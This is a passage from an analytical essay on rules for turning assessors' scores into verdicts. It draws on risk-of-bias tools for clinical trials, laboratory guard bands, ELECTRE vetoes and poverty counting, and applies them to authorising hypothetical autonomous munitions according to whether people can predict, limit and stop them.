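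Because the trials were the same each time, a reader who trusted only trials rated as good could have reached either conclusion about the drug, depending on which scale they picked. Perfect agreement between assessors using one scale would not have prevented this. The total quality scores had no significant association with the trials' results, but whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received which treatment did. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the drug's benefit by 35 per cent on average, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 57 per cent. Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing the relevant conditions individually.

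Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), whose own list dated from 1990, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* that the comparison was unfair to groups that had since revised their scales. They agreed, however, that readers should be critical of how much such lists differ. Newer lists would remove the difficulty only if they also gave similar results.

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, warned in its first guidance, in 1994, that nobody had shown complex scoring systems to be more reliable (Pacheco and Riera, 2025, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*). That guidance rated a trial's risk of bias as high if the trial failed even one criterion.

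Its current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, dates from 2019 and has five domains, each rated "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, a review that used the tool, explains how these ratings combine. The overall rating is low only if every domain is low, and it is high if any domain is high. Concerns in several domains can also make it high. The worst domain therefore largely decides the result, but further deficits still count, which they do not under Sahoo's minimum.

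Cochrane revised its tool for assessing risk of bias in randomized trials partly because studies had found the older version only moderately reliable, according to *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the new version. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply the new version independently to 70 trials. The raters' agreement on the overall rating was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.16). They were experienced, but had trouble with the new terminology, the wording of the questions and the subject matter of the trials.

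Other studies vary a great deal. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane's published ratings of 109 physiotherapy trials, made with the older tool, with an outside team's ratings. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* found 171 studies that at least two separate review teams had rated with ROBINS-I, a related tool for non-randomised studies. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports how well its human reviewers agreed when using RoB 2.

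| Study | Who rated | Overall rating | Single domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* | Separate teams | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.62 |
| *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* | Separate teams | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Minozzi and colleagues (2020) | Four raters in one study | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (effect of being assigned a treatment) | Reviewers in one study | 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.87 |

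The studies used different versions of kappa and different trials, so only large differences between their kappa values mean much. The review of professional sport reported 0.91 between its two raters, far above any of the overall figures in the table, but they belonged to one team and rated the studies in their own review.

The error arithmetic suggests that assessors should agree less on the overall rating than on single domains, because a mistake in any domain can change the overall rating. They did agree less with the older tool, where kappa was 0.19 for the typical domain and 0.02 for the overall rating. With ROBINS-I, however, agreement was slightly higher on the overall rating than on any domain. This may be because an obvious flaw in one domain often settles the overall rating, so disagreement about the other domains doesn't change it.

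In an extreme case from the study of language-model assistance, assessors judged the effect of actually following a treatment in 20 trials. The reviewers and Cochrane both rated all 20 as high risk, mainly because the trial reports lacked the necessary information. They agreed completely, but their ratings could not distinguish better trials from worse ones. Missing information may have had a similar effect on the language model's scores for cyber operations.

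Weapons assessors might agree more closely than these reviewers, because they can run another trial of an abort mechanism, whereas a reviewer has only the published report. But a ministry assessing its own weapon has a stake in the rating, which a reviewer seldom has. It would be unwise to assume good agreement until someone has measured it.

### Ways to improve agreement

Much of the disagreement between assessors can come from ambiguous criteria. In Nayak and colleagues' index, for example, the top of the Time scale is "hours or more" and 0.5 has no description, so a rater has to guess how to score ten minutes. The model's instances agreed least on this condition. An anchored criterion would give a score for each of several intervals. For the ability to intervene, it might specify how many of 20 trials a crew must stop in time to score 0.60.

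Separating the facts from the judgement also helps. *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler tool for assessing clinical trials, in which reviewers first record what happened, such as whether patients knew their treatment, and then judge how much bias resulted. A weapons assessor could likewise record that a crew took 25.2 seconds and then judge whether that was fast enough. If two assessors disagreed, they would know whether to recheck the recorded time or discuss the floor.

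Wang and colleagues tested a draft of their tool on junior reviewers and compared their answers with those agreed by two of its developers. Four of the first five users misjudged whether researchers had analysed patients in the groups to which they were originally assigned. The panel removed this as a core item and covered part of the problem under missing data, and later users judged the core items correctly. Testing criteria on their future users makes sense for weapons too, but removing a difficult criterion is riskier there. If the condition is necessary for control, assessors need a better way to judge it. Pacheco and Riera likewise wonder whether the simpler tool will bring back old problems.

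Written guidance for the particular task can improve agreement considerably. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters first assessed five trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis, with a kappa of −0.15. The team then wrote instructions for answering each question in that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The practice round and the instructions took about 40 hours.

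Guidance of this kind relies partly on conventions, which may differ between teams. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, drawn from their review of remote treatment for alcohol and drug use. When a report gave no sign of departures from the planned treatment, they answered that there had probably been none. Had they answered "no information", the trial could not have received a low-risk rating in that domain. Their choice is reasonable, but it is the opposite of that made by Nayak and colleagues, who treat missing information as a bad sign. Two ministries whose assessors agree closely among themselves could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a weapon because they treat gaps in the file differently. To avoid this, they would need to share the guidance, including the rule for missing information.

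The guidance should also specify what assessors are scoring. D'Souza and colleagues cite a study of 267 reviews, 81.7 per cent of which wrongly applied RoB 2 to a whole trial instead of to a particular outcome. The equivalent mistake with a weapon would be to score its design when the criteria concern a planned deployment.

In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool* (2017), da Costa, Beckett and colleagues found that training had a large effect on agreement and a smaller one on accuracy. They randomly assigned four doctoral students to two kinds of training. Two attended an hour's lecture, while the other two also received detailed instructions and discussed ten practice articles with an experienced rater, which took about eight hours in all. Each pair then rated 56 trials on six items.

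| | Lecture only | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two students | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Kappa between the pair's agreed rating and the experts' | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people measuring outcomes knew the patients' treatment, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. If the experts were right, the training had taught the students to make the same mistakes. The result is tentative because each group had only two students. One of the experts had also done the training, which may have brought the trained pair's ratings closer to the experts'.

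In a separate comparison reported by the GRADE Working Group (2021), training and shortened guidance raised agreement between pairs of reviewers on the overall rating from "poor" to "near perfect". This comparison also measured whether the reviewers agreed, not whether they were right.

Double rating can expose errors through disagreements between assessors. Suppose two assessors judge every condition independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound weapon on it, and an equally good third assessor decides when they differ. The verdict on a condition is then wrong only if two of the three are wrong, which happens 0.7 per cent of the time. A sound weapon fails the conjunctive rule in under 4 per cent of assessments, compared with 23 per cent with a single assessor, and the third assessor judges fewer than one condition in ten.

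A ministry more worried about unsafe weapons could fail a condition whenever either assessor fails it. If each assessor has a 5 per cent chance of missing a deficiency, both would miss it 0.25 per cent of the time. But 40 per cent of sound weapons would also fail. If conditions are scored on a scale, the ministry could average the two assessors' scores, which would reduce a typical random error from 0.10 to about 0.07.

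These gains again depend on independence. The adjudicator should examine the evidence before seeing the other two assessors' verdicts, and the assessors should not all come from the unit that wants the weapon. Discussion within one team is a poor substitute for independent adjudication. Da Costa and colleagues found that the pair with minimal training still agreed too little with the experts after settling their differences.

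Double rating can't reveal a mistake that all the assessors share, so a ministry also needs some cases with known answers. It could give assessors the file on a munition whose crew it had already tested, withhold the results, and compare the assessors' scores with how often the crew stopped the munition.

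## Rules that combine floors with scores

A ministry can also use cases with known answers to measure how large assessors' errors usually are, and build that figure into its rule. Laboratories do this when they certify that a product meets a limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes a "guard band", a margin beside the limit that allows for measurement error. A laboratory can then report a pass, conditional pass, conditional fail or fail, instead of only a pass or fail.

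Suppose the ministry puts a band of 0.10 on each side of its floor of 0.60. A score above 0.70 then meets the floor, a score below 0.50 misses it, and a score from 0.50 to 0.70 sends the weapon to further review, which might mean more trials of its abort mechanism. System C scores 0.58 for the ability to intervene, so it would go to further review.

The width of the band should depend on the size of the assessors' typical error. ILAC illustrates the four results with a band equal to the measurement's 95 per cent uncertainty, which is often about twice its typical error. A band of 0.10 therefore suits a typical error of 0.05. If assessors' errors were typically 0.10, the band would have to be 0.20, the zone would run from 0.40 to 0.80, and all five of System B's scores would need review.

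If the review doesn't settle the matter, a weapon still in the zone should fail, because doubt should favour the people it could harm. Speeding tickets follow the opposite rule, since police issue one only when they are very confident that the driver broke the limit. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because the same result can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one.

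### Floors first, then a total

The simplest combined rule uses floors to exclude weapons and a total to compare the rest:

1. Compare every score with its floor.
2. Exclude any weapon that misses a floor, and review any score in the zone.
3. Calculate a weighted total for the remaining weapons and rank them.

The first two steps are the separate check that Nayak and colleagues demanded. System A's 0.10 rules it out before anyone calculates its total. System B passes. System C also passes if the review finds that it just reaches 0.60, and it then ranks first, with 0.92 against System B's 0.75.

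High scores can still offset low ones, but only above the floors. This makes the trade-off questions that Munda and Nardo recommend easier to answer, because nobody has to say what would make up for being unable to stop a munition.

The rule jumps awkwardly, since System C is excluded at 0.59 and ranks first at 0.60. Its crew would still need 24 seconds to stop the munition, compared with 15 for System B's crew. System B would rank first only if the ability to intervene had more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. A buyer who thinks it wrong to rank System C above System B probably wants a higher floor.

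### Floors on a few conditions

A ministry that believes only some of the conditions are necessary can set floors for those and let high scores on the others offset low ones, as long as the total reaches a pass mark.

The result can then depend on which conditions have floors. If the ministry follows the December 2025 draft, which prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, it sets floors for prediction and limits. System A scores 0.95 on both, which clears the floors, and it passes with its total of 0.78. If the ministry instead sets a single floor, on the ability to intervene, System A fails.

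The result also depends on which scores go into the total, a choice that is easier to overlook. If prediction and limits have their own floors and also count in the total, System A's high scores on them help offset its low score on intervention. If the total covers only the other three conditions, System A gets (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.95) / 3, or about 0.67, and fails at a pass mark of 0.75. A ministry that wants high scores to offset low ones only among the conditions without floors should leave the conditions with floors out of the total.

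System A's manufacturer would prefer floors on prediction and limits, and so might an army that already owns the munition. People with no stake in a particular weapon should therefore choose which conditions have floors. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) addresses a similar question about weights. It quotes an earlier work by Foster and Amartya Sen, which holds that the weights don't need a referendum but must remain open to criticism and have reasonable public acceptance. A ministry can publish which conditions have floors, and why, even if its test results are secret. A good reason for a floor would be that the condition does something no other condition on the list can do, once the ministry has allowed for interchangeable means.

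### A veto for large shortfalls

The ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy and others have developed since the 1960s, compare options in pairs. Roy (1991), in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, explains how they test the claim that one option is at least as good as another. The criteria that support the claim must together have enough weight, and the first option must not fall too far behind the second on any single criterion. Each criterion's "veto threshold" is the largest tolerable shortfall, and a larger one defeats the claim "whatever the other performances are".

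Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with four equally weighted criteria, each scored out of 10:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option Y | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option X has the higher total, but it scores 3.1 lower than Option Y on the last criterion. That gap exceeds the veto threshold of 3, so Option X cannot count as at least as good as Option Y. Option Y is never more than 1.2 behind Option X on any criterion, and the method wholly or partly disregards differences that small, so Option Y ranks higher.

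A rule with a veto doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a buyer compares Systems A and B on five equally weighted conditions, with a veto threshold of 0.50. To count one system as at least as good as the other, the rule requires support from conditions with 75 per cent of the weight. System A is better on four conditions, which have 80 per cent of the weight, but it is 0.65 behind on the ability to intervene, so the veto applies. System B is better only on that condition, and its 20 per cent of the weight falls short of the 75 required. ELECTRE therefore classes the two systems as incomparable. That may be a fair description of the munitions, but the buyer still has to choose between them.

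A ministry deciding whether to authorise a weapon needs to compare it with a fixed standard, as ELECTRE's sorting versions do. If the ministry compared it with a rival instead, a munition that nobody can stop would not be vetoed for that if the rival were equally unstoppable. Suppose the standard is a score of 0.60 on every condition, with a veto threshold of 0.10 and the same 75 per cent requirement. With equal weights, a weapon passes if at least four of its five scores reach 0.60 and none is below 0.50. Systems A and C both reach 0.60 on four conditions. System A falls short on the fifth by 0.50 and fails, while System C falls short by 0.02 and passes. The rule is therefore unsuitable if people need at least 0.60 on every condition.

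ELECTRE usefully separates a criterion's weight from its veto threshold. Roy notes that ranking criteria by weight may give a considerably different order from ranking them by veto threshold, without any inconsistency. In Nayak and colleagues' index, Audit had so little weight that even a score of 0 could not fail a weapon. Under ELECTRE, Audit could keep its small weight and still block a weapon that leaves no records.

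The thresholds need as much justification as any floor. Figueira and colleagues say the thresholds have no "true value" and that analysts and the decision-maker construct them together. In the versions that rank options, adding a third option can reverse the order of two others, so a manufacturer might gain by entering a design it never intends to sell. The sorting versions avoid this because each weapon's result depends only on its own scores.

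Sorting can also use more classes than pass and fail. Figueira and colleagues give an example with four: "not advised", requires significant modifications, requires slight modifications, and "always advised". System C looks like a case for slight modifications, since its crew needs to be only 1.2 seconds faster.

### Counting failures

Alkire and Foster use two kinds of cut-off to identify poor people. The first applies within each dimension. For example, an adult with fewer than six years of schooling is deprived in education. The second, k, is the minimum number of deprivations for a person to count as poor. It can range from one to the number of dimensions, though *Counting Approaches*, a chapter on such methods, reports that researchers have rarely required deprivation in every dimension.

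The choice of k strongly affects how many people count as poor. Alkire and Foster assessed 19,752 Indonesian adults on spending, body mass and schooling. With k at one, 57.7 per cent counted as poor, compared with 22.5 per cent at two and 3.9 per cent at three.

For weapons, each score below its floor is a failure, and k is the number of failures that rule the weapon out. When k is one, this is the conjunctive rule. Alkire and Foster suggest setting k to one when every deprivation is a terrible human rights abuse and the data are highly reliable. Reliable data matter for weapons too, because when k is one, a single error in the data can fail a sound weapon.

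Counting is easy to apply because the assessor only has to decide whether each condition meets its floor. Ratings such as "poor" and "fair" are enough, and a high score on one condition can't cancel a failure on another. But with k at two, System A passes, because it has only one failure and the severity of that failure doesn't affect the count. A weapon that scored 0.60 on four conditions and 0 on the fifth would also pass, although the index would reject it for a weighted total of only 0.48.

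Permanyer and Riffe object in *Multidimensional poverty measurement* that simple counting can't account for how deprivations interact. For example, a munition that is unpredictable and impossible to stop is more dangerous than one that its crew understands poorly and nobody clearly answers for, but a simple count gives each two failures. Unequal weights, which Alkire and Foster allow, solve part of the problem. Suppose a failure on the ability to intervene counts as 2, a failure on any other condition counts as 0.75, and a weapon fails if its total is 1.5 or more. Then a weapon fails if people can't stop it or if it fails any two of the other conditions. If a particular pair of failures is especially dangerous, the ministry can add that pair to the rule.

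### A profile without a total

An assessor can also report the five scores without combining them. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single figure can measure something real and attract attention, and "non-aggregators", who consider the weights arbitrary and would publish only the separate indicators.

The handbook's example is an index of technological achievement on which Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. But Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for the internet, while Finland scores 19 and 86. A minister in either country would learn more from these separate scores than from the totals. The handbook suggests showing them in a spider diagram, with one axis for each indicator, or using shades to show how high each score is. Sahoo's display of six metrics has a similar purpose. For the munitions, one colour could mark scores above 0.70, another those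 in the review zone, and a third those below 0.50.

### The three munitions under each rule

The next table applies these rules with equal weights and a floor of 0.60. Rules that use a total to pass or fail weapons have a pass mark of 0.75. A score between 0.50 and 0.70 leads to review only if a more accurate score within that range could change the verdict.

| Rule | System A | System B | System C |
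|---|---|---|---|
| Floors on all five conditions (or counting, with k at one) | Fail | Pass | Review |
| Weighted total only | Pass (0.78) | Pass (0.75) | Pass (0.92) |
| Floors on all five, then ranking by total | Excluded | Ranked | Review; ranks first if cleared |
| Floors on prediction and limits, total of all five | Pass (0.78) | Pass (0.75) | Pass (0.92) |
| Floors on prediction and limits, total of the other three | Fail (0.67) | Pass (0.75) | Pass (0.86) |
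| Floor on intervention, total of the other four | Fail | Pass | Review |
| ELECTRE sorting, veto threshold of 0.10 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Counting, k at two | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counting, intervention weighted 2 | Fail | Pass | Review |
| Profile only | No verdict; one score far below the floor | No verdict; all scores above the zone | No verdict; one score in the zone |

System A passes under three rules. With the weighted total, its four high scores make up for the low one. Floors on prediction and limits don't stop it when the total covers all five conditions, because neither floor applies to the condition A fails. Under the count, its failure counts the same as a narrow one.

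System C goes to review under every rule that can exclude a system for failing on intervention alone. It passes under the other rules because its other scores outweigh the shortfall, because ELECTRE allows a shortfall that small, or because a single failure isn't enough to exclude a system. Without the review zone, every "review" in the table would be a fail.

System B always passes, but only narrowly when the rule uses the weighted total. If the pass mark were 0.76, System B would fail on its weighted total and the other two would pass, even though only System B clearly meets every floor.

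System C scores higher than System A on every condition, so no rule should pass System A and fail System C, and none in the table does. A ministry can use pairs like this to check a more complicated rule before adopting it.

### Which rule for which purpose

Setting a floor on every necessary condition, with a review zone, seems best for authorising use. This gives a definite answer in most cases, and only the close ones go back for more evidence. If the ministry isn't convinced that every condition is necessary, ELECTRE sorting or a weighted count would be less strict and still exclude System A. An unweighted count with k set to two is a poor choice because it would authorise a weapon that nobody can stop.

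A buyer ranking designs should first reject any that miss a floor, then rank the rest by total score. ELECTRE's comparisons are a useful check on the winner. If the top design is incomparable with the runner-up, the ranking depends on letting strengths offset a large weakness.

A profile is usually enough to monitor one weapon over time, because it shows which condition has changed. If the ministry also wants a total, it should keep the weights the same from year to year, as the OECD handbook advises for studying change.

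A measure from poverty research may work better for a whole arsenal. Alkire and Foster multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of dimensions in which those people are deprived. Suppose an army judges ten types of munition on five conditions, and counts a type as failing if it fails at least one condition (k = 1). Three types fail, on one, two and three conditions respectively. The measure is 6 failures out of a possible 50, or 0.12. If one of the three then fails another condition, the share of failing types stays at 30 per cent, but the measure rises to 0.14. The army can also calculate how much each condition contributes to the measure.

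Another version of the measure includes how far each failing score falls below its floor, as a share of that floor. System A's shortfall on intervention is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 0.83. The radio link that raised its score to 0.30 would reduce the shortfall to 0.50, so the army's records would show the improvement even though the munition would still be below the floor.

### When a score becomes a verdict

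The best practical argument against publishing any total is that people will treat it as a verdict, even if its makers warn against it. This has happened with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws in software. Its user guide warns that the base scores "should not be used alone to assess risk". Many organisations use them that way anyway, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a guide to deciding which flaws to fix first. More than half of known flaws have a score of "high" or "critical", but attackers exploit only about 5 per cent. IBM reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute complained of the same misuse in 2018. The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues proposed could lead to similar misuse, because it uses the total without the separate check.

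The reply is that an official who receives only a profile, without a total, must still weigh the conditions to reach a decision, and does so privately. One official might authorise System A because its crew is so well trained, and another might refuse it because the crew can't stop it, and neither would have to say how much weight they gave to training. A published formula at least lets other people see how much of one condition is allowed to make up for a lack of another, and object to it.

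This reply justifies publishing the rule and its weights, but not a total for every weapon. A ministry could publish each weapon's profile and verdict, and calculate totals only for weapons that meet every floor. A salesman could not then quote 0.78 as System A's official score. Anyone could still average the five published scores, but they would have to defend the weights themselves.

### What to record

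Outsiders can check a verdict only if the record lets them work it out again. The international standard for testing laboratories, which ILAC quotes, requires a report to identify the results that a statement of conformity covers, the requirements that the item meets or fails, and the decision rule. A weapon's record needs somewhat more, as this example for System C shows:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
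| Object of the assessment | Munition, software version, crew training, and the planned area and period of use |
| Evidence | 25.2 seconds to stop the munition, with the number and conditions of the trials |
| Scores | Each assessor's own scores, the agreed scores (0.58 for intervention) and their likely error |
| Gaps | Anything nobody tested, and how the assessors scored it |
| Floors and zone | 0.60, with review from 0.50 to 0.70; who set them, when and why |
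| Rule | Floors on all five conditions; a total, with its weights, only to rank weapons that pass |
| Result | Review, because of the ability to intervene |

Some of this will be secret, but the ministry can still publish the rule, the result and the condition that decided it, and show the full record to an inspector with the necessary clearance.

To confirm which condition decided the result, the inspector can change one score at a time. System C would pass if its intervention score rose above 0.70, but changing any other score would not make it pass. If a weapon misses two floors, it would still fail after either score alone was raised, so the record should name both.

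The same test can be applied to a weapon that passes on a weighted total. If System A's score for the ability to intervene fell from 0.10 to 0, its total would be 0.76 and it would still pass. If its score for accountability fell from 0.95 to System B's 0.75, its total would be 0.74 and it would fail.
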